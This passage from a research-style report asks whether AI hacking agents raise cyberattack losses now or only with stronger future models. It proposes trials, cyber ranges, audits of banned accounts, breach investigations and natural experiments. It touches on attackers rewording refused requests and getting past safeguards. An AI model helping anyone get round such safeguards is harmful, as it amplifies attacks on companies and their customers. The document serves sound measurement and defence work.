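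About 2.1 million servers could be reached through the affected feature, and one security researcher had already seen what looked like attackers searching for them. Nobody had reported mass attacks by early November. Administrators who knew about the flaw could protect themselves in the meantime by switching the feature off.

Large companies are slow to apply available fixes. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, a Red Hat executive estimates that the 500 largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Red Hat sells help with this problem, but the estimate is close to Verizon's 43 days.

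### Who benefits least

Some organisations can't install a fix. Staff at a large US power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's code that their scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. He couldn't, because another program had installed it and only that program's maker could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which program that was. Other software has no active maintainer, so there is no one to act on an agent's report about it.

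Small organisations without security staff face a similar problem. An agent could scan their systems, but somebody has to set it up, judge its advice and restore the system if a fix breaks it. They do better when they subscribe to online software, because the supplier installs fixes for every customer at once.

Organisations that don't use agents for defence can lose even if the total number of break-ins hardly changes. In an invented example, 1,000 companies are each attacked once a year with a 2% chance of success, which gives 20 break-ins. Agents then raise the attackers' chance to 3%. Half of the companies use agents to remove 60% of their weaknesses, which lowers their risk to 1.2%, and the other half do nothing. The total rises only to 21, but break-ins at the companies that did nothing rise from 10 to 15.

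| | Break-ins before | Break-ins after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 companies that use agents for defence | 10 | 6 |
| 500 companies that do nothing | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 21 |

National statistics would barely change, even though half of the companies would be 50% more likely to suffer a break-in. The real difference could be larger, because attackers would have a reason to concentrate on the slower half.

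### Short-term danger and long-term gain

Anthropic argues that strong models will eventually favour defenders, because developers will catch flaws before releasing their software, but that the period before then is dangerous. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, agrees about the early danger in a memo described in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). The alliance expects attackers to gain more at first, because companies designed their patching routines for a slower flow of flaws.

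A simple model shows how both can be true of the same program. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers add 100 a year, and people find and fix 10% a year, so the total stays at 1,000. Agents then raise the share found and fixed each year to 40%.

| | Fixes published in the year | Flaws left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 1,000 |
| Year 1 | 400 | 700 |
| Year 2 | 280 | 520 |
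| Year 3 | 208 | 412 |
| Eventually | 100 | 250 |

Users who install every fix promptly are safer from the first year, but those who don't face four times as many published flaws that year. Attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw. The gain would also be smaller if agents led developers to introduce more flaws. With 200 new flaws a year, the program would settle at 500 flaws instead of 250.

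Some evidence suggests that the supply of flaws runs down. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 curl findings as low severity, as we would expect if people had already found most of the worse ones. But curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by then, including a serious one only weeks before. A stronger model can also find many more flaws in code that a weaker one has already searched. Mythos Preview found 271 in Firefox soon after Mozilla had searched an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

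The short-term danger is harder to find in the data so far. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published vulnerabilities had risen steeply in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers were known to exploit had not grown from the year before. If the many new fixes were already giving attackers easy targets, the number of exploited vulnerabilities should have risen too. But that figure counts the different flaws attackers use, not the number of victims they reach with each one, and the data end in June, before most of the Glasswing reports had reached a maintainer.

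Restricting the strongest models was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws. Most of the companies in Glasswing could use that time because they control their own code. Open-source projects have used much less of it. Seven months after the programme began, they had patched at most 12% of the reported flaws. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones.

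## What evidence would settle the question?

The evidence so far is consistent with two possibilities. Released agents may already add substantial harm that crime statistics are too coarse to show, or they may add little, with most of the increase still to come from stronger models. To test these possibilities, we have to state each one precisely enough that a study could prove it wrong.

The "harm now" hypothesis is that publicly released agents, with their safeguards on, raise victims' yearly losses from cyberattacks by at least 10%. The baseline is a world where nobody released those agents but attackers still had older hacking tools and open-weight models.

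The "harm later" hypothesis is that today's released agents add less than 10%, but that agents as capable as today's restricted models would add 10% or more if developers sold them with the same safeguards. Both hypotheses are false if even the restricted models would add less than 10%.

Researchers could reasonably draw the line at 5% or 25% instead of 10%, but they should fix the number before they see any results. The Frontier Model Forum still lists as open questions how test performance translates into risk and how much evidence it takes to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

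Both hypotheses are about ordinary losses, because a study lasting a year or two couldn't measure the frequency of events as rare as a successful attack on a power grid. Researchers would have to assess that risk separately.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what six kinds of study should find under each hypothesis, and a result that would fit both.

| Study | Prediction if harm now is true | Prediction if harm later is true | Result that fits both |
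|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People finish attacks much more often with a released agent than with an open-weight one | Released and open-weight agents help about equally, and a restricted model helps much more | Every agent beats ordinary tools |
| Range with live defenders | Released agents often beat the defences of a typical small company | Defenders usually stop released agents but not restricted models | Agents win when nobody is defending |
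| Developers' misuse records | Many accounts reach real victims and cause confirmed losses | Most accounts only write tools, or fail before they steal anything | Developers ban more accounts |
| Review of a random sample of breaches | Released agents made the difference in at least one eleventh of losses | They made the difference in a much smaller share | Attackers often used AI, but nobody can tell whether it mattered |
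| Natural experiment | Attacks rise among people who gain access to a released agent | Attacks rise only when a stronger model goes on sale | Attacks rise everywhere at once |
| Risk model with measured inputs | The whole estimated range for today's agents is above 10% | The range is below 10% for today's agents and above it for stronger ones | The range for today's agents includes 10% |

The figure of one eleventh follows from the 10% line. If losses would have been $100 million without the agents and are $110 million with them, the agents caused $10 million of the $110 million.

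### A trial with agents

RAND's trial compared people who had chatbots with people who had no AI, and its later test ran an agent without human participants. A new trial could test people using agents. Everyone would get a search engine and ordinary hacking tools such as Metasploit. One group would get nothing else, a second would also get a chatbot, a third would get a released agent with its safeguards on, and a fourth would get an open-weight agent.

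The trial would need novices, technical people who have never worked in security, and professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission. Researchers would assign the tools at random within each skill level. Each person would have eight hours to attack a network that nobody has written about online. Every participant would need a fresh copy of the network, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had left behind.

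The main outcome would be whether a person finished the attack. Researchers would also record each completed step, the time it took and every refusal. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks, so the network should include some.

The number of people needed depends mostly on the comparison with open-weight agents. The table applies the sample-size formula from the discussion of RAND's trial to assumed success rates.

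| Comparison | Assumed success rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Released agent and ordinary tools | 30% and 5% | About 33 |
| Released agent and open-weight agent | 30% and 15% | About 118 |

With 118 people in each agent group and 33 in each of the others, the trial needs 302 people at each skill level, or 906 in all. Paying novices and technical people $50 an hour would cost about $240,000. Professionals at $150 an hour would add about $360,000 and would be hard to recruit, so a first trial could leave them out. RAND spent less than $20 on models for all its challenges, and at that rate the models for all 708 people with agents would cost less than $15,000. That is low enough that researchers could also run each agent alone many times on the same networks, to see whether novices help or get in the way.

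The research team would hold the data, but the developer would have to agree to keep the model unchanged during the trial. The developer should still apply its usual monitoring and bans to participants' accounts, because an exemption would make the agent look more useful to attackers than it is. The contract should also protect the team's right to publish. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

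Researchers could also test some of the same people again six months later, on new networks, to see how much practice with AI improves their results. Even a perfect trial would measure only the change in success rate, which is one part of the harm calculation.

### Ranges with live defenders

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders, although this makes them much more complex and expensive to build and makes their results depend on the defenders' skill. Testers could account for differences in skill by repeating each attack against three levels of defence: nobody watching, one administrator who checks alerts during office hours, and a security team on duty day and night.

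There would be four attackers: a skilled person with ordinary tools, a released agent, an open-weight agent and a restricted model. Testers would randomize the order and not tell the defenders which attacker they faced. On some days there would be no attack, because defenders who know one is coming will treat every alarm as real. Simulated employees would log in, move files and mistype passwords so the attacker's activity didn't stand out.

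For each attack, testers would record when it started, when it first set off an alarm, when the defenders cut the attacker off and when the attacker reached the data. These times matter because a fast attacker can succeed even after setting off an alarm. In a hypothetical example, a skilled person sets off an alarm after 12 hours and reaches the data after 20, while an agent sets one off after 10 minutes and reaches the data after two hours. The defenders have eight hours after the alarm to stop the person, but less than two hours to stop the agent.

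| Time the company takes to act on an alarm | Skilled person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Fails | Fails |
| 6 hours | Fails | Succeeds |
| 24 hours | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The agent is far easier to detect, but it still does better than the person against the company that takes six hours to respond. Using the agent makes no difference against the other two companies. To estimate harm from such results, researchers would need to know how many real companies respond at each speed. Incident-response firms and companies that sell monitoring services have much of that information.

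Fifty attacks per attacker would usually be enough to detect a difference between success rates of 10% and 33%. If each attack takes a day and two defenders earn $1,000 a day each, comparing two attackers at one level of defence costs $200,000 in defenders' pay, not counting the cost of building the network. The result would apply to networks like the one in the test, and it would not show how often criminals attack such networks.

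### Independent access to developers' records

Trials and ranges can't show how many attackers use released agents, but developers have records that could. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts left open whether attackers had changed or Anthropic had become better at catching them. An outside team could reduce that doubt by choosing the accounts itself and using the same rules for every developer and year.

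The team would draw a random sample of banned accounts from each quarter. It would also sample accounts that had done security work without being banned, to estimate how much misuse the developer had missed. If a developer had one million such accounts and the team found 4 malicious ones in a sample of 2,000, the estimate would be about 2,000 malicious accounts, with a plausible range of roughly 500 to 5,000. Even this wide range would be much more informative than a count of bans.

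Two people would grade each account separately, without seeing its date, and a third would settle disagreements. Hiding the dates would keep graders from treating recent cases as more serious because they expect attackers to be improving. A fixed coding scheme could look like this:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What was the user doing? | Crime or espionage; authorised testing; unclear |
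| What did the user attack? | A practice system; somebody else's system; nothing |
| How far did the attack get? | Preparation; entry; movement inside the network; theft or damage |
| What did the agent do? | Gave advice; wrote code; ran some commands; ran most of the attack |
| How much skill did the user show without the agent? | Little; some; professional; unclear |
| What happened after a refusal? | The user stopped; reworded the request; switched to another tool |
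| Does anyone outside the company confirm the harm? | Yes; no |

If two graders each spend an hour on each of 3,000 accounts, at $100 an hour, the grading would cost $600,000. Privacy would be a harder problem than cost, because most of the unbanned accounts would belong to innocent customers. To protect them, the team could work on the developer's premises, see only the parts of each session that concern hacking, and take no customer data away.

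The records would leave out anyone running an open-weight model privately and would rarely show what a victim lost. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and threat-intelligence teams build a shared database linking AI misuse with malicious activity. This would help researchers match accounts to victims.

### A random sample of breaches

Published reports of AI attacks are a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because researchers write about them for their use of AI. A better study would start from all breaches reported to regulators or insurers, whether or not the attacker used AI. Researchers could draw 400 of these cases at random and offer each victim a free investigation.

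Investigators would first look for evidence that the attacker used AI, such as recovered prompts. This evidence is hard to find because an agent usually runs on the attacker's computer, so its logs rarely end up on the victim's. Investigators could therefore ask AI developers to search their records from around the time of the attack for the victim's name, internet addresses and stolen file names.

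They would then have to judge whether the AI mattered. One panel of experts could read an account of the attack with all mention of AI removed and estimate how much skill the attack required. Another could estimate the attacker's own skill from their mistakes and earlier activity. If the attack required much more skill than the attacker had, the agent probably supplied the missing skill. Using separate panels would help prevent experts from assuming that the AI was important just because they know the attacker used it.

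Suppose investigators conclude that 20 of the 400 breaches, or 5%, would not have happened without a released agent. The plausible range is about 3% to 8%. The whole range is below one eleventh (about 9%), so the result would count against harm now, provided these breaches cost about as much as the others. But if investigators missed half of the cases in which an agent made the difference, the true share would be 10% and harm now would be true. They could check how many such cases they miss by including some staged attacks in which the researchers know exactly what the agent did.

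Investigators should also record which software the attacker exploited and how the attacker set the ransom. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) predicted that language models would make it worthwhile to search for easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, and to base each ransom demand on what is on the victim's machine. The paper judged some of these attacks still too expensive to use widely in 2025. Even where no prompts survive, a clear rise in such attacks would be evidence that AI had changed the economics of crime, though not proof, because criminals could change their methods for other reasons.

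Investigating 400 cases at an assumed $20,000 each would cost $8 million, making this the most expensive of the designs here, but also the most direct test of current harm. It would miss breaches that nobody noticed, and many small companies keep too few logs for investigators to work out what happened.

### Using releases and withdrawals as experiments

In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher decides who gets a product. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that phased product launches were an underused opportunity for such experiments. If a company launches later in some regions because it lacks computing capacity, people in those regions can act as a comparison group until the product arrives.

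Withdrawals can work the same way. If a developer blocks exploit writing on a certain date, researchers can check whether people who relied on its agent carry out fewer attacks. Even a service outage of a few hours could help, since its timing is probably unrelated to crime. Researchers could see whether attacks from servers known to run the agent pause while other attacks continue. A pause would show that attackers were using the agent, but they might finish the work later.

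Restricted access is harder to use as evidence, because attackers can buy or steal accounts from people who have it. Researchers also need to group attacks by the attacker's location, since a criminal with early access can attack victims anywhere. Police and security companies have some of this information, but they often can't tell where an attacker is.

The usual way to analyse such data is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer launches an agent in region A six months before region B. Before the launch in A, gangs in each region carry out 200 successful attacks a month. Afterwards, gangs in A carry out 260 a month and gangs in B carry out 220.

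effect = (change in A) − (change in B) = (260 − 200) − (220 − 200) = 40

Without the agent, monthly attacks in A would probably have risen by 20, as they did in B. The agent's estimated effect is therefore 40 extra attacks a month, or 18% more than the 220 otherwise expected in A. This holds only if attacks in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the launch.

The table shows two ways in which the estimate could be wrong.

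| What actually happened | Attacks in A | Attacks in B | Estimated effect | True effect, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A had an agent, and everything else changed equally | 200 to 260 | 200 to 220 | 40 | 40 |
| Gangs in B downloaded an equally good open-weight agent | 200 to 260 | 200 to 260 | 0 | 40 |
| The agent did nothing, but a new software flaw helped gangs in A more | 200 to 260 | 200 to 220 | 40 | 0 |

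In the open-weight example, agents caused 40 extra attacks in each region, so the comparison found no effect. That estimate is correct for a developer deciding whether to withdraw its own agent, but wrong for a government that wants to know how agents as a whole have affected crime.

A shared trend, such as the software flaw, cancels out only if it affects both regions equally. Gangs in region A specialise in the faulty product, so a flaw that everybody could exploit looks like an effect of the agent. Researchers can partly check for this by seeing whether the two regions followed the same trend in earlier years, and by repeating the calculation with a false launch date. Neither check would reveal a flaw that happened to appear in the same month as the agent.

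### A natural experiment with Mythos Preview

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) applies this method to Project Glasswing. It compares 13 organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. From October 2025 to September 2026, the number of vulnerabilities published in the Glasswing organisations' products rose by about 120% relative to the number in the Chinese firms' products. Repeating the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

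The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Against 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40% and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison had to end in May because Anthropic gave roughly 150 unnamed organisations access in June. It therefore leaves out the months when the Glasswing firms' numbers rose most.

The Chinese firms also had their own AI models, so Mosk's main estimate measures the benefit of Mythos Preview over those models, not over working without AI. The launch may also have affected the comparison group. Afterwards, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and more in other firms' code, apparently including Chinese firms' code, though the evidence for that is thin. Extra reports on Chinese firms' code would make the effect of Mythos Preview look smaller than it was.

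Mosk also checked whether publishing so many flaws had helped attackers. The number of flaws that attackers exploited in the Glasswing firms' products didn't change measurably compared with the 26 large firms. The data rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but mainly because the Glasswing firms published many more flaws.

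Differences in detection make the Chinese comparison less reliable for attacks than for published flaws. Among exploited flaws published before the launch, evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of publication for the Glasswing firms but 175 days later for the Chinese firms, so a study that follows each flaw for three months misses most of the known attacks on Chinese products.

These results can't show whether the harm is happening now or will come later, because the attackers did not have Mythos Preview. But other researchers could repeat the study's method when a restricted model becomes public, since it used mostly public records and needed no permission from Anthropic. They would need better data on attacks, because exploitation is rare and is often discovered late.

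### Risk models that combine tests and expert estimates

None of the studies above measures total harm, so researchers need a way to combine their results. One way is to use the models of Murray and colleagues, which multiply the four factors of the harm calculation.

Experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A computer then picked a random value for each factor from one expert's answers and multiplied the values together. Repeating this many times, with different experts, gave a range of possible yearly losses.

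Expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine types of attack. However, human experts gave estimates for only one type, the extortion of small and medium-sized companies, which weakens this result. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. When they compared the two methods on the extortion model, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

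AI seemed to reduce harm in two types of attack, espionage by top state groups and extortion of large companies, but this may partly be a product of the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. A narrower range can lower the average even if nothing else changes. For example, three equally likely losses of $1 million, $2 million and $30 million average $11 million. If a simulated expert lowers only the largest, to $9 million, the average falls to $4 million.

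All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so one good study wouldn't remove most of it. Suppose researchers know each factor to within a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they know the total harm to within a factor of about four. A trial that measured the success rate perfectly would narrow that only to a factor of about 3.3. If the same experts are too pessimistic about all four factors, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

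The models assume that attackers can get past safeguards, so Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that they do. If only 30% of attackers got past the safeguards, the estimated extra harm would fall by 70%. The models also leave out new defences that companies might adopt, and they don't treat rare catastrophes separately.

Building such a model takes a lot of expert time. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for the extortion model, and only nine of the 43 people invited agreed to take part. The test results are public, but much of the best information about attacks belongs to victims and security companies. Expert estimates also can't show whether a predicted change has happened. The models would be much more useful with measured success rates from trials and cyber ranges, numbers of attackers from developers' records, and losses from breach investigations.

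### How to compare present and future models

People who compare today's agents with future ones often change several things at once. They might compare a novice using a released agent that has safeguards to a spy attacking a power grid with an unrestricted future model. The future model will look far more dangerous, but much of the difference comes from the spy, the target and the missing safeguards.

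A fair comparison keeps the attackers, targets, safeguards and measure of harm the same for every model generation. The table gives invented estimates of the extra yearly harm from one group of criminals attacking the same companies.

| Model | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Today's released model | $2 million | $15 million |
| Stronger restricted model | $6 million | $40 million |

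In this example, the restricted model without safeguards is 20 times as harmful as the released model with them. If both models have the same safeguards, the restricted model is only about three times as harmful. Removing the safeguards from the released model multiplies its harm by 7.5, so a reliable way around them would be a bigger problem than the next generation of models.

Testers should repeat the comparison for each group of attackers and give every model the same budgets.

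The tools that attackers would otherwise use also have to stay the same across comparisons. If researchers compare each new model only with the one before it, they can miss a large but gradual change. If each of six generations increased harm by 10%, the total increase would be 77%, but no generation would look alarming beside its predecessor. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing new models against a reference model, which would help if the reference stayed fixed for several years. Researchers would still need a separate comparison with the newest open-weight model to show what withdrawing a product would achieve today.

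Suppose such a comparison found that released agents add 15% to losses and that a restricted model with the same safeguards would add 60%. Released agents would already be causing harm, but most of the potential harm would not yet have happened. Developers would have good reason to strengthen the safeguards on the agents they already sell and to delay releasing the stronger model.
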